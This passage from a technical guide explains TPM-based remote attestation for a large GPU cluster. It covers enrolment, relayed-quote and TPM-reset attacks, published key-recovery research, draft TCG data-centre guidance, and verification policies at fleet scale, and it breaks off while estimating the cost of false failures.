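2. The verifier checks that a TPM maker it trusts signed the certificate. It then computes the AK's name, which is a hash of the key's public half and settings, and chooses a random secret. A function called MakeCredential encrypts the name and the secret to the EK. According to *TPM2 MakeCredential*, this step can run entirely in software, so the verifier doesn't need a TPM.
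3. The node gives the challenge to its TPM. The TPM's ActivateCredential function decrypts it and releases the secret only if the TPM has a key with that name.
4. The node returns the secret. If it is correct, the verifier records that the EK and AK are in the same TPM, and it may issue a certificate for the AK.

In simplified form, the challenge is:

`challenge = Encrypt_EK(name of AK, secret)`

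Suppose an intruder on node gpu-0417 sends the EK certificate of its neighbour, gpu-0418, with an AK from gpu-0417. The certificate isn't secret, so the intruder can get a copy. But the TPM on gpu-0417 can't decrypt the challenge. If the intruder forwards it to gpu-0418, the TPM there can decrypt it but has no key with the right name, so it doesn't release the secret.

In step 2 the verifier must also check the AK's settings to confirm that the key is restricted and can't leave its TPM. Otherwise, the intruder could create an ordinary key in software, load it into gpu-0418's TPM to pass the challenge, and then use it to sign invented quotes. The intruder can't lie about the settings, because they are part of the AK's name.

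The verifier can save a round trip by encrypting the AK's certificate with the secret and sending it with the challenge. Only the right TPM can then recover the certificate. *What Attestation is* warns operators not to put these certificates in a public log, because an attacker who couldn't solve the challenge could copy the certificate from the log.

Keylime, an open-source attestation system, uses a registrar separate from the verifier to check the link between the EK and AK when a node registers (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026, *PRA-TLS*).

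ActivateCredential doesn't show the verifier which firmware the TPM is running. The Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) describes an alternative with the same number of messages. The verifier encrypts a temporary key to the EK, and the TPM uses that key to authenticate a statement containing the AK's name and the TPM's firmware version. The verifier can then reject an AK if the TPM's firmware has a known flaw.

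### From a random number to a credential

A node enrols an AK once, but it needs a new quote every time the verifier checks it:

1. The verifier sends a new random number and a list of PCRs.
2. The TPM hashes the selected PCR values into one digest. With the AK, it signs this digest, the random number, its firmware version, its clock and a count of its resets.
3. The node sends the signed quote, the PCR values and the event logs.
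4. The verifier checks the signature against the AK it enrolled for this node, and checks that the random number is the one it sent.
5. It hashes the PCR values and compares the result with the signed digest. It then replays the logs and compares their entries with its reference values and policy.
6. If everything matches, the verifier issues a credential that expires soon, perhaps after an hour.

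Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay (2024), in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, advise against trusting a device that fails any of these checks. They also recommend a time limit after which the verifier treats the evidence as stale.

During maintenance, operators can use the reset count to check whether a node restarted. If an operator tries to restart a node to apply a new dbx list and the count hasn't changed, the node didn't restart and is still running what it booted before.

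The credential can be a certificate for a key that the node created inside its TPM. An intruder who later gets root can use that key while on the node but can't copy it elsewhere. Because the credential is short-lived, the node must pass attestation again to keep its access.

### Quotes relayed from a healthy machine

Suppose gpu-0417 has booted a malicious kernel. When the verifier sends its random number, the kernel forwards it to gpu-0418, gets a quote from the TPM there, and returns that quote and gpu-0418's log as its own.

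| Check | Result for the relayed quote |
|---|---|
| A genuine TPM signed it | Passes |
| It contains the right random number | Passes |
| The log reproduces the PCR values | Passes |
| The measurements match the reference values | Passes |
| The signature is from gpu-0417's AK | Fails |

A verifier that accepts a quote from any genuine TPM, without checking that the TPM belongs to the node being verified, can be made to trust a compromised node that forwards an acceptable quote from another machine's TPM. *simTPM* (2019), which describes a TPM for mobile devices, calls this a cuckoo attack and credits Parno with identifying it. Fedorkow and colleagues call a similar substitution an Asokan attack.

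The second machine can be outside the cluster. An attacker can buy a server with a genuine TPM and feed that TPM whatever measurements the verifier expects. *SGXIO* (2017), a design for protecting input and output on Intel processors, prevents this by giving the checking software the right TPM's attestation key in advance. For a cluster, the equivalent is to record each server's EK before its first enrolment and accept only AKs that the recorded TPM has proved it holds. If the verifier instead records whichever EK arrives first, an attacker can relay the enrolment too, and the verifier will associate the wrong TPM with the node from then on.

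Recording the keys doesn't help as much if the intruder also has root on gpu-0418. The intruder can then use gpu-0418 to obtain a credential in that node's own name and fetch data for gpu-0417. Keeping the credential's key in the TPM stops the intruder from copying the key, but not from sending requests through gpu-0418.

### Linking the TPM to a serial number and a rack

An EK certificate identifies a TPM, but the operator needs to know which server contains it. Asking the server for its serial number isn't enough, because the number is often just data in flash memory that someone can change or copy. The Trusted Computing Group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024) describes certificates that make the link harder to fake:

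| Certificate | Who signs it | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Initial device identity (IDevID) | Usually the server maker | The server's model and serial number |
| Local device identity (LDevID) | The operator | The server, under the operator's own name for it |
| Platform certificate | The server maker | The server, its parts and its TPM's EK |

An IDevID ties a device's serial number to a private key that stays in the TPM, so another machine can't copy it. The node uses this key to prove its identity when opening an encrypted connection. For network equipment, Fedorkow and colleagues require the manufacturer to also supply a certificate for an initial AK, with the same serial number. If the serial numbers in the two certificates differ, the verifier may be looking at a quote relayed from another machine.

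Buyers should check who signed the IDevID. STMicroelectronics' *ST33KTPM-IDevID provisioning profile ST1 description* covers TPM chips that come with identity and attestation certificates from the chip maker's own certificate authority. These certificates probably can't contain the serial number of the server the chip is later installed in.

A platform certificate contains the server's serial number and its EK, so it is well suited to checking a delivery. If an integrator later installs GPUs or network cards, it can add a signed delta certificate listing the changes. However, a platform certificate in the standard format can't be used to open an encrypted connection, so a node may also need an IDevID or LDevID.

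These certificates don't cover a node's rack position, which the operator decides after delivery. The operator can record each node's serial number, EK hash, BMC address, switch port and rack slot in an inventory. The serial number and EK should come from the maker, separately from the shipment. A technician scans the serial label while mounting the server, and the switch reports which port the node is using. The operator should hold back any node whose EK appears on an unexpected port. A port match is weaker evidence than a signature, since it shows only where a cable is plugged in.

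The record is also reliable only if the TPM is still in its original server. Fedorkow and colleagues warn that if someone moves a stolen TPM into a counterfeit device, attestation may not reveal the difference. A draft from the Trusted Computing Group, *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026), would address this by recording the TPM's identity in the processor's own root of trust.

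### Certificates that NICo can't match

To check an EK certificate, a verifier needs the certificate of the authority that signed it. Each TPM maker has at least one of these authority certificates, and a new batch of servers may need one that the operator doesn't have.

In NICo, a node with an unmatched EK certificate fails attestation and enters the state `Failed/MeasurementsCAValidationFailed`. An administrator can list these nodes with `tpm-ca show-unmatched-ek`, which usually prints a link to the missing authority's certificate. The administrator then downloads the certificate, checks it and installs it with `tpm-ca add`.

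NVIDIA deliberately left this step to a person, who must check that the file comes from a reputable source. If NICo followed the links automatically, an attacker could present a fake TPM whose certificate led to a fake authority, and NICo would then accept any TPM that authority approved. It is safer to get the file from the TPM maker's website and confirm its fingerprint with the server maker. NICo can also import a whole directory of certificates, which is convenient before a large delivery but makes a bad file easier to miss.

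Even with the right certificate authority installed, a match shows only that the TPM is genuine. An attacker's TPM from the same maker would also pass, so the operator still needs to compare the endorsement key (EK) with the inventory record.

Some TPMs have no EK certificate. The Trusted Computing Group's *Infrastructure CMC Profile for EK/Platform Certificate Enrollment for TPMv1.2 Specification* acknowledged that manufacturers often failed to issue one, although it covers an older generation of TPMs. *Peacock* (Cochavi Gorelik, Fadlon and colleagues, 2026) notes that some certificates are available only from an external service, so the operator should check with the TPM's maker before concluding that a certificate doesn't exist.

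If the EK has no certificate, the verifier can check it against a list of known EKs. Microsoft's *Key Attestation* describes three methods that Windows servers support: checking a hash of the EK against an administrator's list, checking its certificate, or accepting the client's claim that the key is from a TPM. The last is useless against a compromised node. A list identifies the exact TPMs that the operator expects but can't show that they are genuine, so its reliability depends on how carefully someone collected the keys. Where certificates exist, it makes sense to check both the list and the certificate.

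### Replaced motherboards and copied records

The TPM is usually on the motherboard, so a replacement board brings a new EK. Some TPMs are part of the processor, and replacing the processor then has the same effect. If the technician copies the old serial number onto the new board, the verifier receives a known serial number with an unknown EK, as it would from an impostor. At a replacement rate of 2% a year, a cluster of 4,000 nodes would have 80 such cases a year.

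The verifier should therefore reject the new EK until someone matches it to a repair record and the new board's documents. The operator should then remove the old EK, revoke the old AK's certificate, and delete any local keys from the old board before it leaves the building. Otherwise, whoever receives the board may be able to enrol it as the original node.

An EK can occasionally change even when the node has not been repaired. *Device Identity Attestation with tpm2-tools* (Struk, 2020) quotes William Roberts's warning that some TPMs support a command that replaces the seed, after which the TPM derives a different EK. The operator should investigate such a change before enrolling the node again.

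An inventory error can let one node enrol as another. If someone creates a new node's record by copying gpu-0418's and forgets to change the EK hash, gpu-0418 can enrol under either name, while the new node fails to enrol. The database should reject any EK hash, serial number or rack slot already in use. It should also raise an alarm if one EK appears on two switch ports, since this could mean a copied record or a relay.

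### Identity without measurements

Some operators check only that the expected TPM answers and ignore its PCRs. Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* ranks this as the weakest of four approaches to attestation, but the least work to run. Operators don't have to maintain reference values, and a firmware update can't cause a node to fail the check.

The check proves that the node can use the TPM listed in its inventory record. That is enough for an operator to keep unknown machines out of the cluster, notice when a server has moved, or send each node the right configuration. But a node with a bootkit still has the same TPM and passes the check, so the operator shouldn't release model weights or storage keys based on identity alone.

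## Protecting the TPM from physical and timing attacks

Recording each server's EK stops one machine from attesting as another, but only if the TPM keeps its private keys secret and its PCRs reflect the measurements the boot code sent. Researchers have broken both conditions on real machines. An attacker who copies a node's private AK can sign false quotes on any computer. An attacker who can reset the TPM doesn't need the key, because they can send false measurements to the node's own TPM and have it sign the quote.

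### Discrete, firmware and integrated TPMs

A discrete TPM is a separate chip, either soldered to the motherboard or on a plug-in module. A firmware TPM is a program that runs on a security processor, such as AMD's Secure Processor or Intel's Management Engine, inside the main processor or chipset. An integrated TPM, such as Microsoft's Pluton, is dedicated hardware inside the processor's package.

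| | Discrete | Firmware | Integrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to someone who opens the case | The bus to the processor, and the chip's power and reset connections | The processor's power supply, and the flash chip that stores the TPM's data | Little, without dismantling the processor's package |
| Exposed to an intruder with root | Signing times, and resets if the server's firmware allows them | Signing times, and bugs in the security processor | Signing times, and bugs in the block's firmware |

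*TPMScan* (Svenda, Dufka and colleagues, 2024) tested 78 TPM versions from six makers and searched public certification records. Discrete chips commonly had security certificates, while Intel's and AMD's firmware TPMs and Pluton had none. But certified chips have also had serious flaws, including two described below. The paper's Pluton examples are PC processors, so a server buyer may have to choose between a discrete TPM and a firmware one.

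### Reading and changing messages on the bus

A discrete TPM exchanges messages with the processor over a bus, and Bureau Veritas' *TPM Sniffing Attacks Against Non-Bitlocker Targets* calls eavesdropping on this bus inherent to the design. Someone with a probe on the bus can read anything the TPM sends unencrypted, including disk keys. Reading the traffic alone doesn't help an attacker forge a quote, because the private AK never crosses the bus.

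An attacker who can change the messages between the processor and the TPM can defeat attestation without compromising the keys. NCC Group's *TPM Genie* describes an early interposer, a device that sits between the two and can alter everything that passes. It could put false measurements in the PCRs.

Linux can use encrypted and authenticated sessions to send commands to the TPM. According to the kernel documentation's *TPM Security*, these sessions are based on a TPM secret that changes at every reset, so they fail if someone resets the TPM. But the kernel has to read the first public key over the same bus that carries the commands, and an interposer on that bus could substitute its own key. Another program therefore has to check the key against the endorsement key (EK) certificate once the system has started.

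Kernel developers agreed in August 2025 to turn this feature off by default. Fenner (2025) had measured about 135 milliseconds of overhead and argued that an attacker could get around the protection by intercepting every request instead of only some. McDowell (2025), reviewing the patch, thought the benefit was too small to justify enabling the feature by default. A talk at the Linux conference SCALE (2026) still presented it as a defense against a wide variety of TPM attacks.

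### Resetting the TPM and replaying a good boot

Measured boot assumes that the TPM resets only when the host does. Suppose gpu-0417 boots a malicious kernel, and the firmware and bootloader measure it correctly. If the attacker then resets only the TPM, the PCRs return to zero, and the kernel can extend them with the digests from a good boot. The verifier receives a fresh quote signed by gpu-0417's own AK, with a log that replays correctly and matches every reference value.

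Bernhard Kauer reset a TPM in 2007 by connecting its reset pin to ground. In *A Bad Dream* (2018), Han, Shin and colleagues did it with software alone. A TPM loses power when a computer sleeps, so the operating system has to tell the TPM to save its PCRs first. The TPM 2.0 specification was unclear about what the firmware should do on waking if the operating system had skipped this step. On all six TPM 2.0 machines the team tested, the PCRs could come back empty.

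The replay failed on one of the six, a Gigabyte desktop, because its event log included measurements that the firmware had never sent to the TPM, and replaying them gave the wrong values. The five machines with the older TPM 1.2 resisted the attack, four by putting the TPM into failure mode and one by keeping its PCR values.

Intel and Dell were preparing firmware fixes for this flaw, CVE-2018-6622, when the paper came out. Turning off sleep also prevents its exploitation and has no downside for a GPU server. The same paper reported a flaw in tboot, CVE-2017-16837, that let an attacker forge the dynamic-launch registers after sleep. Han and colleagues supplied the patch for tboot.

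Software can also reset a discrete TPM without putting the machine to sleep. On Intel boards, the TPM's reset signal comes from a chipset pin that software can take over unless the firmware locks the pin's settings. *TPM GPIO fail* (2024) demonstrated the reset from a running operating system and reported finding no machine so far that set the lock correctly. Intel replied that its confidential guide for firmware writers covers the lock, and assigned no CVE number. *GPIO locking is broken on Kaby Lake and possibly other platforms* (Kukri, January 2025) reported that the lock still didn't work on many boards running coreboot.

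Malicious UEFI firmware can use the same pin to erase the measurement that Boot Guard made of it. The lock doesn't help because the firmware itself is supposed to set it. Intel declined to treat this as a flaw in Boot Guard, arguing that someone with physical access can attack a discrete TPM anyway. Operators can counter this by requiring Boot Guard's verified mode as well as its measured mode, so that altered firmware doesn't start.

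Physical resets still work too. Werling, Zahin and Seifert (2025), in *Not Discrete Enough*, reset the discrete TPMs in a recent ASRock desktop board and an older Lenovo laptop and replayed good measurements, in about ten minutes altogether. They rate bus encryption as ineffective against this attack because the attacker boots their own operating system, which can communicate with the TPM normally and doesn't need to intercept other traffic. A PIN would protect a laptop's disk key, but entering one at every restart is impractical for 4,000 nodes.

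A verifier may be able to detect resets from the reset count in each quote. An extra reset should raise the count, and the attacker can't edit the number because the TPM signs it. The operator can compare the count with the BMC's record of restarts. Some firmware updates restart a node more than once, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove an attack.

### TPM-Fail: a key recovered from timing

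An attacker can sometimes work out a TPM's private key by measuring how long the TPM takes to sign. *TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) reported this flaw in the elliptic-curve signing of Intel's firmware TPM and a certified STMicroelectronics chip.

For each ECDSA signature, the TPM chooses a new secret number k, called a nonce. The signature consists of r, which the TPM computes from k, and

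`s = (H(m) + d × r) / k   (mod n)`

Here d is the private key, H(m) is the hash of the message and n is a public constant. Anyone who learned k for a single signature could rearrange this to find the key:

`d = (s × k − H(m)) / r   (mod n)`

The affected TPMs signed slightly faster when the nonce k began with more zero bits. An attacker who keeps only the fast signatures gets many equations, each with a little information about its nonce. For example, one nonce in 16 begins with four zero bits, so 1,300 signatures would include about 81 such nonces. Together these give about 324 bits of information, more than the length of a 256-bit key, and a technique called lattice reduction can then find the private key d.

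Moghimi and colleagues recovered a key from Intel's TPM in less than two minutes by timing about 1,300 signatures. The STMicroelectronics chip required just under 40,000. Both attacks ran on the machine itself, but they also recovered a VPN server's key across a local network by timing 45,000 connections. An intruder with root on a GPU node could request the signatures needed for the attack. If the AK used an affected algorithm, the intruder could copy it and keep signing quotes elsewhere after losing access to the node.

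Intel released a firmware update for CVE-2019-11090 in November 2019. STMicroelectronics fixed CVE-2019-16863 in a new version of its chip, which the researchers tested and found resistant.

Svenda and colleagues later found more leaks of this kind, including timing leaks in several Nuvoton chips. The worst was in some old versions of Intel's firmware TPM, where an attacker could recover a private key from nine signatures without timing measurements. An update can't protect a key that has already signed with the faulty code, because anyone who kept those signatures can still recover the key. The operator has to create a new AK after the update and revoke the old one.

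### faulTPM: a key recovered with voltage faults

Firmware TPMs have no bus to tap, but their secrets are only as safe as the security processor that runs them. In *faulTPM*, Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) disturbed the power supply of AMD Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors until the Secure Processor ran their code. They then extracted a secret unique to the chip and used it to decrypt the TPM's stored data, which gave them every key in the TPM. With experience, they could complete the attack on a new machine in two to three hours, using equipment that cost less than $200.

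Because the chip's secret never changes, an attacker who extracts it before a computer reaches its owner can later decrypt the TPM's contents from a copy of the flash chip, which takes about 15 minutes. First-generation Zen chips are even easier to attack, because a flaw in their permanent startup code makes voltage faults unnecessary. In some cases, administrator rights might be enough.

AMD can't repair existing processors with an update, since the weakness is in the hardware. Jacob and colleagues expected a fix in the next generation at the earliest, so buyers of newer AMD machines should ask whether AMD has fixed it. Intel's own security processor now has circuits that detect this kind of fault.

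Software bugs can have much the same effect. The Secure Processor flaw that AMD disclosed in May 2026 may put a firmware TPM on an EPYC server at risk until the operator installs the fix.

faulTPM and the 2025 reset study share an author, Werling, but give different advice. faulTPM recommends discrete TPMs for most purposes, because nobody was known to have extracted a discrete chip's entire contents. The later study recommends firmware or integrated TPMs for new designs, because they remove the external reset. That study concerned stolen laptops, where a single false boot is enough to release the disk key.

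A stolen AK is worse for a cluster than a TPM reset, because the thief can use the key from any computer until the operator revokes it, whereas an attacker who resets a TPM needs control of the node for each false quote. In a guarded hall, a discrete TPM therefore seems the better choice if the server maker confirms that the firmware locks the reset pin. Without that confirmation, a fully updated firmware TPM is probably safer, because any intruder with root access might be able to reset the discrete one.

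### The draft guidance for data centres

In May 2026 the Trusted Computing Group published draft guidance on protecting discrete TPMs from interposers in data centres. It assumes a capable attacker, who can read, drop, change or redirect any message between the processor and the TPM, steal the TPM, and run other boot code on the processor. Such an attacker could hide a malicious kernel in several ways:

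- Suppress its measurement and send the TPM the expected one instead.
- Redirect the true measurements to a second TPM, which may be only an emulator, while the genuine one receives false measurements.
- Reset the TPM after the true measurements have arrived and replace them.

An attacker who injects extra measurements without suppressing the true ones only makes the node fail attestation, because the resulting PCR values match no expected values.

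The defense combines two technologies. DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) gives a processor a key that depends on both a secret inside it and the firmware it booted. SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) lets two components authenticate each other and exchange encrypted messages. In simplified form, the processor's key is:

`key = Derive(processor's secret, firmware measurements, TPM's public key)`

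A boot then works as follows:

1. A root of trust inside the processor's package measures the UEFI firmware and derives the first version of the key.
2. The firmware reads the TPM's public key and adds it to the derivation. The processor's certificate now names the TPM that it is talking to.
3. The firmware uses the new key to open an SPDM session with the TPM. If a message goes missing or arrives altered, the boot software disables the key until the next restart.
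4. The firmware creates a record in the TPM that disappears if the TPM resets, then switches to another key. Later software doesn't have the old key, so it can't recreate the record.
5. Each later boot stage that opens a session checks that the TPM still has the same public key.

If an attacker redirects the first measurements to another TPM, that TPM's key appears in the processor's certificate, and the verifier can reject it. If the attacker switches TPMs later, step 5 fails. The verifier also uses the platform certificate to check that the processor and TPM belong in the same server.

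Adopting the design would require changing the verifier. An ordinary quote of the PCRs doesn't show whether the measurements passed through the protected session, so the draft's preferred option is to hold firmware measurements in the processor's own root of trust. A second option is to keep them in a TPM record that only the holder of the processor's key can write. Firmware updates also need planning because they change the derived key, which cuts off access to secrets bound to the old one. The draft doesn't provide a way to transfer those secrets to the new key.

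Its scope excludes attacks that exploit unknown bugs in genuine firmware, read secrets from the host's memory, or open a chip's package. It also excludes theft of the TPM's internal seeds, so it does not address attacks like faulTPM. Nor does it cover tampering with the links between processors in one machine, which matters for GPU servers with two processors.

The draft also warns about programmable logic chips (CPLDs or FPGAs) that some servers already have on the connection between the processor and the TPM. An attacker who gained remote access to one of these chips might be able to turn it into an interposer. The draft cites no case of this happening. But if a server's BMC can update the chip's logic, a stolen BMC password might be enough, so the operator should check whether it can.

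The document is currently open for comment and tells readers not to design products from it. It includes a stopgap for hardware without SPDM, in which the firmware protects its messages with a key that only the genuine TPM can recover. The stopgap still needs a processor with a suitable internal root of trust, so operators can't add it to most existing nodes themselves, but they can ask for it when they next buy servers.

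### Which attacks matter where

Opinions differ on how much physical attacks matter in a data centre. Sakkinen (2018), in *Documenting the proposal for TPM 2.0 security*, considered an interposer impractical in a building with armed guards, and thought that checking the data from the TPM was far more important. The Trusted Computing Group argues that supply chains are complex enough for a motivated attacker to reach the hardware at some point. Both can be right, because Sakkinen was describing the data centre and the Trusted Computing Group the supply chain.

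| Attack | Guarded hall | Colocation site | Before delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software reset | Main concern | Main concern | Little use, since the next restart undoes it |
| Timing | Low after updates and new keys | Low after updates and new keys | Low, since the operator creates the AK later |
| Bus reading or physical reset | Insiders only | Plausible | Little to gain yet |
| Interposer left in the server | Unlikely | Plausible | Serious |
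| Voltage faults on a firmware TPM | Unlikely, since it takes hours | Possible during a long repair | Serious |

In a guarded data hall, the most likely attacker is an intruder with root access to a node, which is all that a software reset of the TPM requires. A technician could carry out a ten-minute physical reset during a repair, but would also need to boot an operating system of their choice on the node, which custom Secure Boot keys make harder.

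At a colocation site, where the operator rents space in another company's building, the site's staff may have keys to the cage and the operator may have nobody there at night. In the supply chain, an attacker can have a server for days, and whatever they learn or install remains useful after delivery. Second-hand AMD servers with firmware TPMs carry the same risk, because a previous owner had years to extract the chip's secret.

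### Steps for an operator

The cheapest protections are in the server's firmware. The operator should turn off sleep, require Boot Guard's verified mode on Intel machines, and get written confirmation that the firmware locks the TPM's reset pin. The operator should also let only a few BMC accounts update programmable logic, and log every such update.

A discrete TPM chip has its own firmware to update, while a firmware TPM usually gets its fixes through the server maker's updates. Intel's *TPM 2.0* (2025) told customers to check those updates for the fix to a flaw in the standard TPM code that could temporarily stop Intel's TPMs from working. Some chips can't be repaired. After ROCA, a flaw that let attackers work out RSA keys made by certain Infineon TPMs, Intel could update some of its small NUC computers but had to replace others.

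Encrypted sessions are worth using for any program that receives a secret from a discrete TPM, because they stop someone from simply reading the secret off the bus. The program should check the TPM's key against the EK in the inventory before opening the session. The kernel can encrypt its own sessions with the option `CONFIG_TCG_TPM2_HMAC`. An operator should measure the delay this adds on a test node before enabling it more widely, and shouldn't expect it to prevent a TPM reset.

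On delivery, the operator can check the platform certificate and open a sample of servers to look for anything inserted between the TPM and the board. A soldered TPM is preferable to a plug-in module because an interposer can fit into a module's socket. These checks can't reveal whether someone has already copied a firmware TPM's secrets, which is another reason to prefer discrete chips when the supply chain is the main worry.

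Once the servers are in place, locked racks and cameras make it harder to tamper with one unnoticed. Many servers also have a switch that records when someone opens the case. If the BMC reports an opening that matches no repair order, the operator should revoke the node's credentials and inspect the board before enrolling it again. A clean quote isn't enough to readmit the node, because an attacker can produce one with a reset or an interposer.

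## Running attestation across thousands of GPU nodes

An operator can inspect one suspect node by hand, but in a cluster of 4,000 nodes, some attestation checks will probably fail in most weeks, usually because the verifier hasn't been given the measurements for a recent update. The operator needs a policy that accepts routine changes without accepting a bootkit, and a way to handle failures without leaving healthy GPUs idle.

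### Counting the good boots

A verifier needs reference values for every boot the operator considers good. Unmitigated Risk gives the example of a fleet with 3 firmware versions, 2 bootloaders, 4 kernels and 3 initial file systems. One hardware model can have 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72 correct combinations of PCR values, and five models can have 360. Even an operator that wants identical nodes has several combinations during an update, because old and new versions run side by side. *Using Recursive Attestation to Scale Trust in Modern Heterogeneous Cloud Architectures* (Jing, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in cloud services, where changing a virtual machine's memory size can alter its boot measurements.

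The numbers multiply only if the verifier compares whole sets of PCR values. A verifier that reads the event log can approve each component separately, so it needs 3 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 12 approved components instead of 72 sets. For five models it needs 24 instead of 360, assuming each model has its own three firmware versions and shares everything else. Real firmware makes several log entries per version, but these still add up instead of multiplying. But approving components separately means the verifier accepts all 72 combinations, including some that nobody has tested.

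Operators can also reduce the number of combinations. The UKI in the worked build starts without a separate bootloader, and its kernel and initial file system always change together, so three firmware versions and four UKIs make only 12 combinations per model.

### Choosing a policy

| Policy | What the verifier accepts | Assurance | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact PCR match | Listed sets of PCR values | Highest, if the listed values are right | New values after every component update |
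| Event-log policy | Logs whose entries satisfy the operator's rules | High, if the rules cover every entry that matters | One new entry or rule per update, plus knowledge of each vendor's log format |
| Signed baseline | Any PCR values that a trusted key has signed | Depends on who can use the key | A new signature after every update |
| Trust on first use | Whatever the node reported when it was new | Detects later changes only | Almost none at first, then a new approval after every update |

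Unmitigated Risk orders the first three from the strongest and most laborious to the weakest and easiest. Trust on first use is a way to obtain reference values, so an operator can combine it with any of the three.

Exact matching suits a component that the operator builds and that always gives the same measurement, such as a UKI, but it works less well for firmware. According to Keylime's documentation, as quoted by Unmitigated Risk, direct PCR matching is "only useful when the boot chain does not change often".

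An event-log policy handles firmware updates better, but someone has to understand the log entries. Unmitigated Risk reports that Dell puts undocumented configuration data in PCR 6 and that Intel discloses its methods for Boot Guard measurements only under a confidentiality agreement. The Dell machine in NVIDIA's manual had only a separator in PCR 6, so operators need to examine logs from their own server models rather than rely on general descriptions.

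With a signed baseline, the security team tests a new version, signs its PCR values and publishes the signed values. The verifier needs only the team's public key. But the signature on last year's baseline is still valid, so each baseline needs an expiry date or a way to revoke it. Otherwise an attacker can boot last year's vulnerable image and pass attestation.

For a cluster with its own node images, the best approach seems to be exact matching for the UKI and an event-log policy for the firmware and Secure Boot entries. The build system can compute the UKI's hash before any node boots it. Most firmware values have to come from test nodes. These should preferably include several nodes from different deliveries, because a modified server is easier to notice when its measurements differ from the others.

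### Reference values from vendors

Operators would have less work if vendors published the expected measurements for each release. The Trusted Computing Group defines a format for this, the Reference Integrity Manifest, and an Internet Engineering Task Force working group developed a more compact one, CoRIM. In both formats the vendor signs the values, so the verifier can check where they came from.

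Few vendors publish reference values. The standard for network devices by Fedorkow and colleagues requires software suppliers to provide signed ones, but server makers don't have to follow it, and according to Unmitigated Risk most don't. In April 2026, Unmitigated Risk found nobody publishing such values at scale for server firmware, Linux kernels or bootloaders.

NVIDIA is a partial exception, since its reference values for PCRs 0 and 7 of its switch trays are in CoRIM format. The operator still has to collect values for PCRs 1 to 6. A vendor's manifest also can't cover settings the operator chooses, such as the operator's own Secure Boot signature database (db).

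### Four systems in use

NVIDIA's server-provisioning software, NICo, compares the PCR values in a node's report with sets of reference values called bundles. Each bundle belongs to a profile, which consists of a machine's vendor, product name and BIOS version (for example, Lenovo, ThinkSystem SR670 V2, U8E122J-1.51). A profile can have several bundles. If a node's report matches none of them, the node fails and waits in the state `PendingBundle`.

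Because the BIOS version is part of the profile, a BIOS update should put a node in a new profile with no bundles. All the updated nodes would then fail until someone approves a bundle for that version. One approval covers every node with the same values.

An administrator can approve values in three ways:

- Promote a report that a node has already sent. This is the safest way, because the administrator can read the values first and compare them with the closest existing bundle.
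- Approve the next report from a machine or a profile, once. If the approval is for a profile, the first node to report sets the values for the others, and that node could be the compromised one.
- Approve every new report automatically until further notice. In this permissive mode NICo records measurements but rejects nothing on the basis of them.

NICo checks a machine when it first joins, after a tenant releases it, and when its attestation status changes while it is free. The check covers the scout image that NICo boots for this purpose, but not the operating system that a tenant boots later. A tenant who wants evidence about that system needs another verifier.

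Google makes the job scheduler the verifier. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines*, which describes the system as of May 2024, explains that one machine can have several roots of trust, such as one for the main processor and another for a network card. For each machine, Google's management system generates a signed policy from the hardware that should be installed and the software that should be running. The policy lists each root of trust's identity, firmware version and expected measurements.

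Google stores this policy on the machine it describes. This is safe because the machine can't change a signed policy, and another machine's policy would contain the wrong hardware identities. The machine could still present an old policy of its own, so each policy has a serial number that Google can revoke. The scheduler keeps local copies of the revocation list and the public keys that verify policy signatures, so it can check a machine without contacting any outside service. If the machine passes, it receives short-lived credentials for the job.

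Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation* describes the Host Attestation Service, which runs in a locked-down environment in each Azure cluster. It checks each host's Secure Boot keys and revocation list, and whether Secure Boot is on and debugging is off. A host that passes receives credentials that only it can decrypt. If a host fails, Azure blocks all communication with it and opens an incident.

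Keylime is available to any operator. Peters and Almasi (2021) reported that IBM Cloud used it to check hardware before running customers' workloads and again afterwards. At the time, IBM planned to extend it to its whole fleet.

| | NICo | Google | Azure | Keylime at IBM Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it checks | On arrival and after each tenant | Before scheduling work, and at other set points | Before a host handles customer data | Before customer workloads, then repeatedly |
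| After a pass | Certificates for the management service | Short-lived job credentials | Credentials tied to the host | The node can run customer workloads |
| After a failure | No certificates, and a new attempt every minute | Automatic reimaging | Isolation and an investigation | Removal from the customer pool |

When a machine fails attestation, Google reimages it first, because most of its attestation failures come from bugs in software rollouts. Microsoft requires an analysis before the host can return to service. Google's method probably restores capacity sooner, but reimaging can destroy evidence of an attack. An operator can get most of the speed and keep most of the evidence by saving the quote, the event logs and a copy of the boot files before reimaging.

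### Verifier load

A single verifier can handle a large cluster. *Bootstrapping and Maintaining Trust in the Cloud* (Schear, Cable and colleagues, 2016) introduced Keylime and reported that its verifier checked up to 2,500 quotes a second on one six-core server. The test nodes returned prepared quotes, so this rate excludes the time a TPM takes to create one. A real TPM took 725 milliseconds to create a quote, and the verifier took under 5 milliseconds to check it.

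Network delay limits attestation throughput more than processing does. Fifty verifier processes handled 937 quotes a second when the round trip took 4 milliseconds, but 208 when it took 100 milliseconds. The verifier should therefore run in the same data centre as the nodes.

Newer measurements of the TPM's delay vary. Rezabek and colleagues measured about 0.55 seconds per quote over 500 runs on a hardware TPM. Extracting the event log and comparing it with the PCRs took about 0.2 seconds in their tests. An Intel firmware TPM took 2.1 seconds per quote in *TPM-Attest* (2026), a design for detecting cheating in computer games.

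With the figures from Rezabek and colleagues, a verifier with 50 workers, each handling one node at a time on its own processor core, would check 4,000 nodes in 4,000 × 0.75 ÷ 50 = 60 seconds. With the slower TPM, it would take about three minutes. If the operator repeats the check every hour, the verifier is idle most of the time.

### The cost of wrong answers

The larger cost comes from GPUs that sit idle because a healthy node failed. According to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), an NVIDIA B200 cost $9.52 an hour to rent on 28 November. The estimates below use that price for 4,000 nodes with eight GPUs each, or 32,000 GPUs. The other inputs are assumptions:

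- A node takes 15 minutes to restart and pass attestation.
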